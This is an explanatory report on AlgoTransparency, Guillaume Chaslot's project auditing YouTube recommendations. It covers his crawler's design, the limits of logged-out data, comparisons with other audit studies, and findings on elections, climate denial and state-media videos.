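# AlgoTransparency: Guillaume Chaslot's Audit of YouTube Recommendations

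## What is AlgoTransparency, and who built it?

AlgoTransparency is a project that records which videos YouTube recommends and publishes the results. Guillaume Chaslot, a French programmer who had worked on YouTube's recommendation system, began collecting the data in 2016 and launched the project with five collaborators in the spring of 2017. The project is an audit, a systematic test in which the tester chooses a system's inputs and records its outputs without seeing its code.

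### Up next, autoplay and the missing number

YouTube shows a list of suggested videos, headed "Up next", beside the video that is playing. The list held 20 suggestions when Chaslot's team described it in April 2017, in a guest post for MediaShift, a site about the media industry. A viewer can click on any of them, and if autoplay is on, one of them starts automatically when the current video ends. The list depends partly on what the viewer has watched before, so two people on the same page can see different suggestions.

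A large part of what people watch on YouTube comes through recommendations. In its own explanation of the system, YouTube describes the share only as "a significant amount" of viewing. AllSides' *YouTube Cut Down Misinformation. Then It Boosted Fox News* (2020), a summary of a news analysis, cites a company figure of 70 percent of the one billion hours a day that people spent on the site. This is evidently the origin of the 700 million hours a day on AlgoTransparency's home page. AlgoTransparency's *Our manifesto* gives the same 70% as a share of video views rather than viewing time. Someone who watches an hour-long recommended documentary and three five-minute clips found by searching gets 80% of their viewing time from recommendations, but only 25% of their views.

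YouTube publishes how many views and likes a video has, but not how often it recommended the video. Chaslot explained to MIT Technology Review in 2018 why this matters, using a video about the Parkland school shooting with 2.5 million views. If YouTube recommended it 50 million times, the recommender could account for the whole audience, with one suggestion in twenty leading to a view. But the public page would look the same if YouTube had recommended it only 500,000 times, and then at least two million of the views must have come from somewhere else, such as people sharing the link. YouTube still withheld the number in 2020, and Chaslot was still trying to change that, according to TNW's *Algorithm researcher says ‘lying on YouTube is still a profitable business’*.

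Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes two ways outsiders can study YouTube's recommendations. They can ask users to donate their watch histories, or they can scrape the site, using a program to open YouTube's pages and copy the recommendations. Chaslot's scraping program visited YouTube as a viewer with no history and followed the recommendations from one video to the next.

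### Chaslot at Google

Chaslot earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Maastricht University and then worked at Microsoft and Google, according to AlgoTransparency's *Who we are*. MIT Technology Review reported that he was at YouTube in 2011 and stayed with Google until 2013, working for part of that time on display advertising. He seems to have spent only months on the recommender itself. He says he used some of that time to prototype a tool that would broaden what people saw. A search for "Ford Focus" would return results on that car first, then on cars in general, and further down the page, things the person had searched for in the past, such as ice skating.

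Accounts of Chaslot's exit from Google in 2013 differ. He told MIT Technology Review that Google fired him for trying to give users more control over recommendations. The magazine asked Google and YouTube about this, but neither addressed it in their response. Berry's *Former Google Engineer Builds Tool to Analyze YouTube’s Algorithmic Recommendations* states the same reason as fact, but the confirmation it cites is a tweet by Chaslot, which is not independent. Katzowitz's *Did YouTube’s recommended videos swing the election for Trump?* also says Google fired him, but "apparently over his performance issues". It also gives Chaslot's explanation that he had upset the company by wanting to stop fake news videos and make Up next more varied. Tubefilter's *Ex-YouTube Engineer Builds Site To Figure Out What Content The Video Site’s* (2018) describes him as "leaving Google", which is compatible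 with either account.

EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation*, a profile by a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation, differs from the other accounts. It describes Chaslot leaving after he failed to convince his colleagues that the algorithm was promoting falsehoods, which reads like a resignation. But the profile is friendly (AlgoTransparency lists EU DisinfoLab among its partners) and may have condensed events. Dismissal is better attested, since Chaslot himself says he was dismissed. The reason is less certain, because none of these accounts includes a statement from Google about it, and Katzowitz names no source for the remark about performance.

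The project depends little on this, because its data came from pages that anybody could open. His inside knowledge matters mainly for the claim about what YouTube's engineers were trying to maximise, and the age of that knowledge is a bigger problem there than his dismissal. A YouTube spokeswoman told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that the system had "changed substantially" in the five years since he worked there.

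### From a program to a project

MIT Technology Review and Berry both date the start of Chaslot's tracking to 2016. At that point there was software but no organisation. The software covered that year's American presidential election, as Katzowitz reported, before the project had a name.

By the start of April 2017, Chaslot had made a tool public. *Youtube and alternative facts*, a 3 April blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, describes a "recommendation explorer" that took a search query and extracted the videos YouTube recommended most often from it. Chaslot had also compared the first twenty of these videos with Google and YouTube search results for the same query. He was then working for Bayes Impact, an NGO that writes open-source software for the public good, so the explorer was presumably a side project.

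The team began using the name AlgoTransparency during the 2017 French presidential election. From 27 March, it ran its script every day on the names of all eleven candidates and posted the results on a new website. *AlgoTransparency* (2017), a listing on Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new products, dates the launch to 19 April, four days before the first round of voting. In the accompanying post, a team member called the election work the "1st project of AlgoTransparency" and said that YouTube was recommending three of the candidates more than the others.

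Sources disagree about when AlgoTransparency began, probably because the program dates from 2016 but the name, team and website date from 2017, the founding year that EU DisinfoLab gives. The project has added to the confusion by treating the earlier data as its own. The timeline in AlgoTransparency's *Our impact* opens with press coverage from February 2018 of the data Chaslot had collected on the 2016 American election.

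Six people led the project in 2017: Chaslot, Adrien Montcoudiol, Soline Ledésert, Nicolas Wielonsky, Frédéric Bardolle and Mathieu Grac. In the MediaShift post, they stated that they worked as part of Data For Good, a French non-profit. An early AlgoTransparency Q&A page lists the same six names and offers the code as open source, for anyone to run with a different query or a deeper search. It also includes a test for readers without programming skills, who could search for a candidate, click on the first recommended video six times in a row and see where they ended up. The team was already developing tools for other platforms.

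Those tools were built, though on a modest scale. EU DisinfoLab's profile is undated but came after the 2020 film *The Social Dilemma*, in which Chaslot appeared. By then, the project was monitoring more than 800 information channels on YouTube and also looking at Facebook, Google's autocomplete suggestions and Twitter's trending topics. It had run on small grants, and Chaslot's fellowship from Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, was now supporting it. He worked mostly with journalists, partly because the tool was complicated and took time to explain. He wanted to hire a team and publish the data in a form that fact-checkers, researchers and the platforms' own employees could use without his help.

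That team does not seem to have materialised. AlgoTransparency currently lists two staff members, Chaslot and Sophie Monnier, a graduate of the École Polytechnique who also teaches deep learning. None of the other five from 2017 remains. It has three advisors: Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley; Brandie Nonnecke, who founded the CITRIS Policy Lab there; and Camille François of Graphika, a company that analyses social networks.

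AlgoTransparency's home page shows the logos of eight partners: Mozilla, Berkeley's School of Information, the Human Rights Center, the Center for Humane Technology, Tracking Exposed, EU DisinfoLab, CITRIS and Graphika. It doesn't describe what each one contributed. Several of the partnerships follow from personal ties, since two of the advisors work at CITRIS and Graphika, Mozilla paid for the fellowship, and Chaslot advises the Center for Humane Technology. Mozilla and Tracking Exposed also provide browser tools that visitors can use to report a bad recommendation or donate their own YouTube data. These donations cover the recommendations that real users get, which a crawler without a viewing history cannot collect.

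### The argument about watch time

In 2017 the team said it aimed to inform citizens about the algorithms that shape their access to information. It now uses sharper wording, saying its mission is to "expose the impact of the most influential algorithms". The home page already describes that impact, stating that YouTube's algorithm maximises watch time, which leads it to favour sensational content and clickbait.

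The longer version is in the manifesto|. Nobody can browse billions of videos, so an algorithm has to select. To select, it needs some measure of success, and the platform decides which. A platform that lives on advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it rewards engagement, meaning clicks, comments and watch time. Divisive and conspiratorial material engages people more than sober material does. An algorithm trained on their behaviour will therefore promote it, even if no one at the company intends that, and people with political or financial motives will learn to supply it. (The manifesto also has social media companies "legally bound" to maximise shareholder profit. That overstates the law, which leaves directors a good deal of discretion, but the argument only needs the advertising incentive.)

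At a 2019 conference in Brussels, Chaslot described how the algorithm affects people who make videos, as TNW reported in *‘YouTube recommendations are toxic,’ says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019). He said they have an incentive to produce borderline content, which comes close to breaking YouTube's rules without doing so. In his account, the algorithm recommends this content because it holds viewers' attention. The content then earns money for its maker and for YouTube, and others copy it.

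Two of the premises are open to challenge. The first is that sensational material holds people longer on YouTube. For this the manifesto cites Mark Zuckerberg's statement that borderline content was more engaging. The statement is more believable because it was awkward for Facebook's chief executive to make, but he was talking about Facebook. At the Brussels conference, a Google spokesperson replied that the company's own studies showed people engaging more with quality content. Google would not tell TNW whether Zuckerberg's finding held for YouTube. Chaslot, a former Google employee, said his experience inclined him to believe Zuckerberg. These statements are the only public evidence on the premise, and Google has an interest in the answer.

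The other premise is that YouTube maximises watch time. This is fairly safe for the years when Chaslot worked at Google. YouTube changed its priorities in 2012, and told Business Insider for *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* that watch time had grown by 50% a year since then. In 2018 the company acknowledged to MIT Technology Review that it used to focus on watch time, and said it was now also looking at how satisfied people were, as measured by surveys, likes, dislikes and other evidence. Katzowitz puts the start of that change in 2016, the year Chaslot began tracking. A system that weighs satisfaction alongside watch time still has the incentive he describes, but diluted to a degree that depends on weights YouTube has not disclosed. The project's home page, which calls watch time "the real objective" without qualification, therefore describes the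 recommender of 2013 better than it describes any version the project crawled.

Crawling could not have settled this in any case, because a crawler collects only the recommendations, and a system that maximises watch time could produce the same list of videos as one that maximises likes. The data can, however, test one prediction of the argument, that sensational videos appear among the most recommended more often than one would otherwise expect.

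In 2017, according to the blog Responsible Intelligent Systems, Chaslot believed that YouTube was not doing this on purpose. The blog's author thought this too charitable, and compared YouTube to someone who throws a party until four in the morning on a weekday. The host does not intend to wake the neighbours, but is still responsible because anyone could have foreseen it. The author also argued that recommending something means vouching for it, as when someone recommends a plumber. The manifesto takes a similar view, holding that platforms should be responsible for the content they promote and that transparency is the first step towards holding them to it.

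### The project in 2026

The website was still online in August and September 2026, with its manifesto, its team page and a link to YouTube, Twitter and Google data, but it is doubtful that anyone still updates it. The timeline in AlgoTransparency's record of its impact ends with videos alleging voter fraud after the 2020 American election, and the latest date on that page is January 2021. The page also describes the European Union's Digital Services Act, in force since 2022, as still being drafted. Waag's *AlgoTransparency*, an entry in a Dutch institute's resource list that was online in June 2026, describes in the present tense an observatory that monitors more than 800 channels. That matches the project's older description of itself, so it is weak evidence that the crawler still runs, and no source establishes when it last did.

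Chaslot has moved into government. Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellows* lists him as a former fellow and as current Senior Scientific Expert in AI and Data Science at PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise for digital regulation. The page is undated, though it includes fellowships that began in 2023, and nothing more recent confirms that he is still there. PEReN was created in 2020. According to the French Ministry of Culture, it analyses how digital platforms work so that the authorities can adapt their rules or write new ones. This is close to what AlgoTransparency set out to do from outside government, though less of PEReN's work is public. PEReN's *Rapport d’activité 2023* says that it omits some projects, or describes them only loosely, because they are confidential.

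## How did the crawler work, and what can logged-out recommendations show?

Chaslot's scraping program, or crawler, imitated someone who searches YouTube, opens a few of the results and then keeps clicking on recommendations. Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues, who were outside the project, give the fullest technical description of it in *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, where they also report on a modified version that they ran in August and September 2019.

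### From a search to a ranking

The user sets four values. These are the search query (q), the number of search results to start from (k), the branching factor (b), which is the number of recommendations to follow from each video, and the depth (h), which is the number of layers of videos, counting the search results as the first. The program then works as follows:

1. It enters the query and takes the first k results.
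2. It opens each result and takes the top b recommendations beside it.
3. It opens those videos and does the same again, layer by layer, until it has h layers.
4. A second module, the analyser, stores the videos and ranks them.

If no video ever came up twice, layer i would hold k × b^(i−1) videos. The most that one crawl can collect is therefore the sum over all the layers:

S = k + kb + kb² + … + kb^(h−1)

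Alfano and colleagues set k, b and h to 5. Each search term could therefore yield up to 3,905 videos: 5 from the search, 25 from their recommendations, and 125, 625 and 3,125 from the next three layers. They used thirty search terms, so the whole study could collect at most 117,150 videos.

The real number is smaller because YouTube repeatedly recommends the same videos. Two search results may both lead to a third video, which may lead back to one of them, so the tree becomes a network with loops. This repetition reduces the variety of videos the crawl collects, but the ranking depends on it. If every recommendation led to a new video, YouTube would have recommended each one exactly once, and none could be the "most recommended".

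The simplest way to rank the videos is to count how often each was recommended. Alfano and colleagues instead used PageRank, which measures the probability of landing on a video when clicking through the network at random. Under PageRank, a recommendation counts for more if it comes from a heavily recommended video. The two methods can rank the same videos differently, so which videos are "most recommended" depends on the method used.

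The French election crawl of 2017 was narrower and deeper. According to the team's MediaShift post, the script searched for a candidate's name and followed the top three recommendations six times. Read literally, this means a branching factor of 3 and a depth of 7, counting the search result as the first level. The post doesn't give the number of search results the script started from, but each could lead to at most 1,093 videos, including itself. The test that AlgoTransparency offered its readers uses the same procedure but starts from one search result and follows one recommendation at each step.

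| Crawl | k | b | h | Maximum number of videos per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues, 2019 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,905 |
| French election, 2017 | not stated | 3 | 7 | 1,093 × k |
| Readers' test | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The project was simplifying when it told readers that its program did the same thing "many many times" and averaged the results. The program explored up to 729 different paths from each starting video, while a reader follows one. The program also had no viewing history, which a reader's browser usually has. Following a path by hand is a good way to see what the crawler does, but a strange video at the end of it is only anecdotal evidence.

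### How the settings shape the result

Most of the videos such a crawl collects are far from the original search. In the 2019 version, 80% of the possible videos are in the last layer, four clicks from the results page. This distance matters because there is evidence that recommendations change along the way.

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, tested the choices that auditors make. They used sock puppets, which are automated accounts or browser profiles with a viewing history that makes them resemble a particular kind of user. From 96 crawls, they compared the recommendations beside the first video with those ten levels down. The average recommended video had 13.7 million views at the top and 6 million at the bottom, so a deep crawl will tend to find more obscure videos than a shallow one, even if YouTube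 hasn't changed. The recommendations at the bottom also came from a less diverse set of channels, though the viewing history that the sock puppets gathered along the way could account for some of that narrowing. The AlgoTransparency ranking describes someone who follows recommendations for a long time better than it describes someone who clicks once and leaves.

The starting point, or seed, also affects what YouTube recommends. Chandio and colleagues gave some sock puppets 32 mainstream videos to watch and others 32 fringe videos, then started each crawl from either a popular video or an obscure one. Changing the seed shifted the average views of the recommended videos by 1.5 or 2.9 million, depending on the history, beyond the differences between identical sock puppets. Changing the history shifted the average by 0.8 or 1.8 million. They concluded that YouTube gives a lot of weight to the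 latest video. They used only one seed of each kind, so the exact figures may not hold for other videos, but a crawl that starts from a candidate's name can't represent YouTube as a whole.

Identical sock puppets also receive different recommendations because of randomness in the system and YouTube's experiments on its users. Alfano and colleagues launched the crawler five times for each search term. The French team ran one search per candidate per day, which gave it plenty of repetition over two weeks but made it hard to tell whether a change from one day to the next was real or due to chance.

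### A viewer with no history

AlgoTransparency described its visitor as "an account that has no YouTube viewing history". YouTube makes logged-out recommendations to a visitor who also has no account or cookies. The distinction probably doesn't matter here, because Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between logged-in sock puppets and ones that only kept YouTube's cookies, although both kinds had watched the same videos beforehand.

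The missing watch history is a more serious problem, because almost everyone who watches YouTube has watched it before. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, said in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022) that bots without a history can reveal the recommender's default settings, but that ordinary users don't see its suggestions in that form.

Chandio and colleagues came close to directly measuring how much a visitor's history affects recommendations by deleting the history of some sock puppets just before the crawl. The videos recommended to these sock puppets averaged 12.3 million views, compared with 8.5 million for those that kept their history, and were about different subjects. So a visitor with no history seems to get more popular videos than a returning one, at least if the returning visitor has been watching videos about contested topics.

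Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, made the comparison with real people. They recruited 99 Americans, who installed a browser extension for nine days. The extension ran 88 searches about the 2020 presidential election and followed Up next five times from each of 45 videos, both in a window where the participant was signed in and in an incognito window, which YouTube does not personalise. The search results were nearly identical in the two windows, which suggests that the first layer of a search-based crawl is roughly what anybody would get.

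The signed-in and incognito trails of recommendations were very different, but they did not differ significantly in how much election misinformation they contained (p = 0.53). In this case, a crawler with no history would have collected different videos from those recommended to signed-in users, but its estimate of how much misinformation YouTube was recommending would still have been about right. It would be risky to generalise from this, because YouTube had introduced policies against this kind of misinformation and fewer than 1% of the roughly 47,000 videos in the study supported it, which left little room for a difference to show up.

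Logged-out recommendations seem to be a poor guide to what YouTube shows people who already watch extreme material, because a crawler with an empty history cannot observe how the site responds to their viewing. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, an experiment on three platforms that accounted for personalisation, found that YouTube promoted extreme content after an account had interacted with far-right videos.

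Logged-out recommendations may omit the effect of reading news on other sites as well as the effect of watch history, because Google also collects data through trackers on news websites. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking*, designed an experiment in which sock puppets interact with news articles and then collect YouTube recommendations, in browsers that permit tracking and browsers that restrict it. If reading news elsewhere affects YouTube, a person who has never opened YouTube could still get recommendations other than the default.

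### Why study the default at all?

One reply is that some recommendations depend more on the video than on the viewer. *Tubes & Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes suggestions based on a user's history from suggestions attached to the video, which probably reflect the past behaviour of many users. It calls the second kind a "mean field". Everyone is exposed to it to some extent, so it is worth mapping even though nobody sees it on its own.

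*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent defence. Its bots opened the French "National News" section of YouTube during the presidential campaign of January to April 2022. Each bot started with no history, picked a video at random, let autoplay select the next four and recorded the suggestions beside them. More than 12,000 sessions produced 1.31 million recommendations. Among those for political figures, the far left and the far right dominated from the first step, when the bots had almost no viewing history.

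The size of that imbalance is uncertain. The paper counts 444,116 recommendations for far-left figures and 150,927 for far-right ones, but only about 303,000 for all YouTube-native creators, the group that is supposed to include these politicians. Its statistical models use smaller numbers, about 88,000 and 15,000. Centrists and the moderate left and right together received fewer than 1,500, so the far-left and far-right figures received far more by either count.

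Figeac and colleagues apply this finding to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risks that their recommenders pose to public debate. They argue that an assessment that looked only at how YouTube adapts to each user would miss an imbalance that exists before any personalisation. This seems right, and it is the strongest reason to take AlgoTransparency's kind of data seriously. YouTube also chose its default recommendations, or at least could change them, whereas a personalised list depends partly on what the viewer has done.

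### The same kind of data, a different conclusion

Ledwich and Zaitsev often disagree with Chaslot. In *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), they concluded that YouTube steers people away from extremist content. Like Chaslot, they used logged-out data. They collected recommendations every day from an anonymous account that had watched nothing, and they name this as the main limitation of their study.

They started from 816 political channels instead of searches, and estimated the traffic that recommendations sent from one channel to another. They multiplied a video's views by ten, the number of recommendations they counted per view, and then by the share of its recommendations that pointed to a given video. If a video has a million views and one in twenty of its recommendations leads to a second video, the estimate is 500,000 "impressions". Popular channels therefore count for more. In the search-based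 crawl, a recommendation beside a video with a thousand views counts as much as one beside a video with ten million, unless PageRank or a similar measure gives the second one more weight.

Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things. A crawl that starts with a search for a conspiracy theory can find many videos promoting it, even while conspiracy channels as a group lose traffic to Fox News and other large broadcasters. The dates also differ. Ledwich and Zaitsev wrote at the end of 2019, the year YouTube announced it would recommend less borderline content.

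They argue that logged-in users probably get similar treatment, because it would be odd for YouTube to use vastly different criteria for anonymous visitors. But even if the criteria are similar, the same algorithm gives different lists to people with different histories. This problem is worst for their most striking claim. Their estimates assume that viewers of white-nationalist channels see the same recommendations as someone who has never watched anything, and that assumption is least plausible for these viewers. Relying on logged-out data therefore weakens their reassuring conclusion at least as much as it weakens Chaslot's alarming one.

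### Real users and trained bots

Brown and her colleagues tried to get around the problem by using real users' histories. As they described for Brookings, they recruited 527 YouTube users in the autumn of 2020 and had them install a browser extension. Each person started from one of 25 videos and had to click the recommendation in a fixed position, such as always the third, for 20 steps. YouTube was therefore responding to a real person's history, but that person's preferences could not affect which recommendation they clicked.

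Conservatives and liberals received slightly different recommendations, with a lot of overlap. Fourteen participants, about 3%, ended up in what the researchers called a rabbit hole, where their recommendations had become both narrow and more extreme than 95% of all recommendations in the study. Everyone's recommendations also drifted slightly to the right, to about the position of *The Wall Street Journal*, by Brown's estimate. The participants came from Facebook advertisements and leaned young, educated and Democratic, so the 3% is not an estimate for YouTube's whole audience.

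Averages can hide a small group like this, and they can also hide events that are rare overall but happen to many people. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) showed this with 100,000 sock puppets in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each sock puppet watched 100 videos from one of five political groups, from very left to very right, and then followed Up next for 20 steps. Channels that the researchers classed as problematic supplied 1.2% of the recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. But 36% of all the sock puppets, and 32% of those trained on centrist videos, received at least one such recommendation. The list of problematic channels included socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and the alt-right, so not all of these encounters would worry everyone.

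The videos themselves hardly became more extreme. On a scale from −1 to +1, the score of the right-wing videos that the very-right sock puppets watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79 over the whole trail. This is hard to reconcile with a steady slide towards extremism, though it is compatible with a small and growing share of bad recommendations.

Haroon and colleagues criticise audits that use untrained sock puppets, because these can't capture what happens to actual users. They avoid that problem by training their own sock puppets on 100 videos of a single political leaning, but this is an unusual viewing history, since few people watch nothing else.

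### What would people have watched otherwise?

None of the studies so far can show how much the recommender changed what people watch, because that requires a baseline for comparison. Alfano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they could not say whether YouTube promoted more conspiracy theories than "some sort of neutral baseline", because they had no way of knowing what that baseline would be. Figeac and colleagues similarly cannot tell whether far-left and far-right politicians dominate the recommendations because YouTube favours them or because they upload far more videos than centrists do. By 2017, Chaslot was partly addressing this problem by comparing the most recommended videos with the search results for the same query. But search results also come from an algorithm and may have biases of their own.

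For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) selected 125 real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then continued with the videos the real person had watched next, while the others followed a rule, such as always taking the top recommendation. Because the four bots started with identical histories, those histories could not explain any later difference between them.

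Across 1,304 such runs, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the ones that copied the person, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender has, "if anything, a moderating role". They also found that when a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos.

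This is the best evidence on causation, and it counts against the view that YouTube's algorithm is the main reason people watch partisan content. But it has limits as a reply to AlgoTransparency. The real people in the panel were using YouTube with its recommender switched on, so their "own" choices already included videos they had clicked on because of its recommendations. The study measured partisanship, so it could miss false videos that aren't partisan, such as a flat-earth documentary. Its viewing records run from October 2021 to December 2022, well after YouTube had revised its recommendations, so a moderating effect in 2022 doesn't rule out a worse recommender in 2016.

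### Running the crawl today

A search-based crawl still seems technically possible. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit published in April, used automated Firefox browsers on machines in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. The browsers searched YouTube, played videos and recorded the search results, autoplay videos and sidebar suggestions, which is everything Chaslot's program needs. The audit is good evidence that such scraping worked recently, but weaker evidence that it works this month, because papers can appear long after their data are collected. Figeac and colleagues' data, for example, were more than four years old when their paper appeared.

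Anyone repeating the 2017 crawl would probably have to rewrite the program. It was built for the YouTube pages of that time, when Up next held 20 suggestions. Chandio and colleagues found at least 40 for each video, with more appearing as the user scrolled down. The machine's location also matters because recommendations can vary by region. Alfano and colleagues, who worked mostly in Australia and Europe, routed their crawler through St. Louis, Missouri, to get American results.

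A logged-out crawler avoids the CAPTCHAs and phone verification involved in creating accounts in bulk. Scraping may also raise legal questions. Lawyers for the University of California reviewed the study by Haroon and colleagues and cited precedents for the view that it violated neither American computer-fraud law nor YouTube's terms of service. Their opinion covered only that study, and a crawl in another country would need its own legal review.

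## What did AlgoTransparency's own datasets find?

AlgoTransparency's published results come from four datasets. Chaslot and his collaborators changed the seeds and how they classified videos each time, so comparing the percentages can't show whether YouTube got better or worse between 2016 and 2020. Only the last dataset used the same procedure for more than a few weeks.

| Data | Seeds | Period | Size | Classification |
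|---|---|---|---|---|
| American election | Searches for "Trump" and "Clinton" | Before the vote of November 2016 | About 8,000 videos | By hand |
| Explorer | Searches about disputed facts | By April 2017 | Top 20 videos per search | Apparently by hand |
| French election | Searches for 11 candidates | 27 March to 10 April 2017 | 1,542 videos | Candidates' names in titles |
| Channel monitor, as used in the 2020 study | Latest videos of up to 1,146 channels | October 2018 to February 2020 | Over 8 million recommendations | Trained classifier |

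### The 2016 American election

A few weeks after Donald Trump's victory, Chaslot reported that more than 80% of the videos YouTube recommended had favoured Trump, whether the search was for "Trump" or "Clinton". The Markup quotes this finding, along with his remark that many of the recommendations were "divisive and fake news". According to CleanTechnica's *Don't Be Evil*, he collected data on more than 6,000 videos over several days before the election, but YouTube referred to 8,000 videos in a statement that Mozilla's *Congratulations, YouTube... Now Show Your Work* reproduces.

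None of these accounts explains how Chaslot decided that a video favoured Trump. Katzowitz reports that the Guardian's journalists later watched 1,000 of the most recommended videos and judged for themselves whether each was likely to have benefited Trump or Clinton. They found that 551 favoured Trump, 92 favoured Clinton, and 357 were neutral or had nothing to do with the election.

That is a ratio of six to one. The pro-Trump videos make up 86% of the partisan ones but only 55% of the whole 1,000, so Chaslot's figure of more than 80% agrees with the Guardian's count only if he left out the neutral videos. It's unclear whether he did. Even if a third of the 551 pro-Trump videos were misclassified and really neutral, the ratio would still be four to one.

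YouTube objected that the sample did not accurately reflect its recommendations before the election. It also said that its recommendations reflected what people searched for, how many videos were available and what people chose to watch. The second objection is more serious, because if people had uploaded six times as many pro-Trump videos, or watched them six times as much, a politically neutral recommender could have produced the same ratio. Neither Chaslot nor the Guardian seems to have measured the supply of videos.

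But YouTube's explanation is compatible with Chaslot's finding. A recommender that follows the interests of its most active viewers can still send a person who searched for "Clinton" mostly to videos against her, including ones that made the false claims about her health that Chaslot found. The data can't show how this affected votes. Katzowitz reports that people had watched the videos in the database more than 3 billion times before the election, but that total includes all views, not just those that came from recommendations.

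### Climate change and the flat earth

Chaslot's recommendation explorer, which he had made public by April 2017, produced even more lopsided results on questions of fact. Responsible Intelligent Systems reported that about 70% of the recommended videos on climate change called it a hoax. By comparison, 25% of Google's first twenty results denied global warming. When the query was whether the earth is flat or round, about 90% of the recommended videos supported a flat earth.

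These percentages probably refer to the twenty most recommended videos. If so, they represent 14 videos on climate change and 18 on the earth's shape, compared with 5 of Google's results. The blog's author describes the 70% as the share of recommendations that follow a video on climate change, which is slightly misleading because the explorer ranked videos from a whole crawl. The recommendations beside a single climate video might have been quite different.

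The comparison with Google is also weaker than it looks. Google's results include pages from newspapers and scientific institutions that may have made no video on the subject. YouTube's own search is a better comparison because it draws on the same videos as the recommender. Chaslot made that comparison too, but the blog gives no figures from it, and no search figures of any kind for the flat earth. The missing figures matter most for the flat earth, because people who accept that the earth is round have little reason to make videos arguing for it. If YouTube's search results were also 90% flat-earth videos, the recommender would have added nothing to the imbalance.

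### The 2017 French election

For the French presidential election, the team collected data more systematically but classified it much more crudely. Its script searched for each of the eleven candidates once a day from 27 March to 10 April, 165 searches in all. The team reported in its MediaShift post that the most recommended results included 1,542 different videos. It then counted the candidates' surnames in the titles. Three candidates accounted for nearly 60% of the names: Jean-Luc Mélenchon of the far left, Marine Le Pen of the National Front, and François Asselineau, who wanted France to leave the European Union.

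The team concluded that YouTube's algorithm "promotes" these three candidates more than the others. But a name in a title doesn't show support. A campaign speech by Le Pen and a video attacking her would each add one to her total, and a title such as "Macron crushes Le Pen in debate" would add one to each candidate's. The count also leaves out videos that discuss a candidate without naming them in the title. Because the team counted names across distinct videos, the 60% seems to give a video that YouTube recommended every day the same weight as one that barely made the list.

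Some imbalance was to be expected, since Mélenchon and Le Pen were major candidates. Asselineau's result is harder to explain, because he was polling below 1%. The same three candidates also ranked highest in searches for any of the other eight. This resembles the 2016 result for "Clinton" searches, and it rules out the simplest explanation, that YouTube was only returning the candidate whose name the script had entered. It doesn't rule out that Asselineau's supporters uploaded and watched an unusual number of videos.

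On some days, half of the videos that YouTube suggested most for a candidate later disappeared from the site. The team gave the example of the videos for Le Pen on "the 27th of April", which must be a mistake, since the post appeared before that date. Most of the disappearances happened because YouTube or the owner had closed the account. The team asked whether those accounts were abusive, but had no answer. Nobody can now check what many of the missing videos were about.

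A study of the next presidential election shows how much the results depend on what researchers count. For *Les Recommandations de YouTube Prédisent les Sondages*, Le Merrer, Trédan and Yesilkanat sent bots through YouTube's French national news section, the same route Figeac and colleagues used, about 180 times a day. They searched the transcripts of the videos the bots played for the candidates' names and added up the length of the sentences that contained them. Candidates' shares of this airtime differed from their shares in the polls by an average of 3.24 percentage points.

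The average makes the match look closer than it was, because most of the twelve candidates had small shares. The error was 8.7 points for Le Pen and 8 for Valérie Pécresse. But Figeac and colleagues counted the recommendations for political figures during the same campaign and found that the far left and far right dominated. A recommender can therefore look roughly proportionate by one measure and heavily skewed by another. Airtime doesn't measure support either, though it at least distinguishes a passing mention from a long discussion.

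### From searches to channels

AlgoTransparency's website at first grouped its results by search query. In 2018, according to Tubefilter, it listed the videos that YouTube recommended most often for queries such as "Donald Trump", "dinosaurs" and "Parkland shooting". The top video for "vaccines facts" supported anti-vaccine conspiracy theories. One of the videos listed for "global warming" was from the children's cartoon *Caillou*, which suggests that the crawler sometimes collected videos that had little to do with the search.

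By 2019, the project was also running a daily monitor that started from a list of channels and ranked recommended videos by how many channels led to them. Chaslot told TNW that most of the top videos were innocuous, but problematic ones occasionally appeared. His main example was a video from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election. For two days, more channels led to it than to any other analysis of the report, although it had relatively few views. Other videos about the report received more recommendations in total.

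Quartz's *Did YouTube help China's anti-Hong Kong propaganda go viral?* gives a different number for the RT video, more than 400,000 recommendations. That seems too high for a monitor that covered thousands of channels. If the monitor opened one video per channel and a video could appear only once in each list of suggestions, it would have recorded at most a few thousand recommendations of the RT video a day. The figure may come from a larger crawl or be an estimate of what users saw, but Quartz doesn't explain it.

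The Quartz article was mainly about a Chinese state broadcaster's video claiming that American agents were behind the protests in Hong Kong. According to AlgoTransparency, on 24 August 2019 YouTube recommended it six times as often as the average video for the search "Hong Kong protestors". But if most videos in a crawl come up once or twice, a video could reach six times the average with only about ten recommendations.

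YouTube answered in a series of tweets, which Mozilla reproduces. Besides objecting that the data came from logged-out browsing, YouTube said that AlgoTransparency counted every recommendation equally, even those far down the list, as if a user could select all of them at once. YouTube also said that the project's channels did not represent the site as a whole and that it could not reproduce the results.

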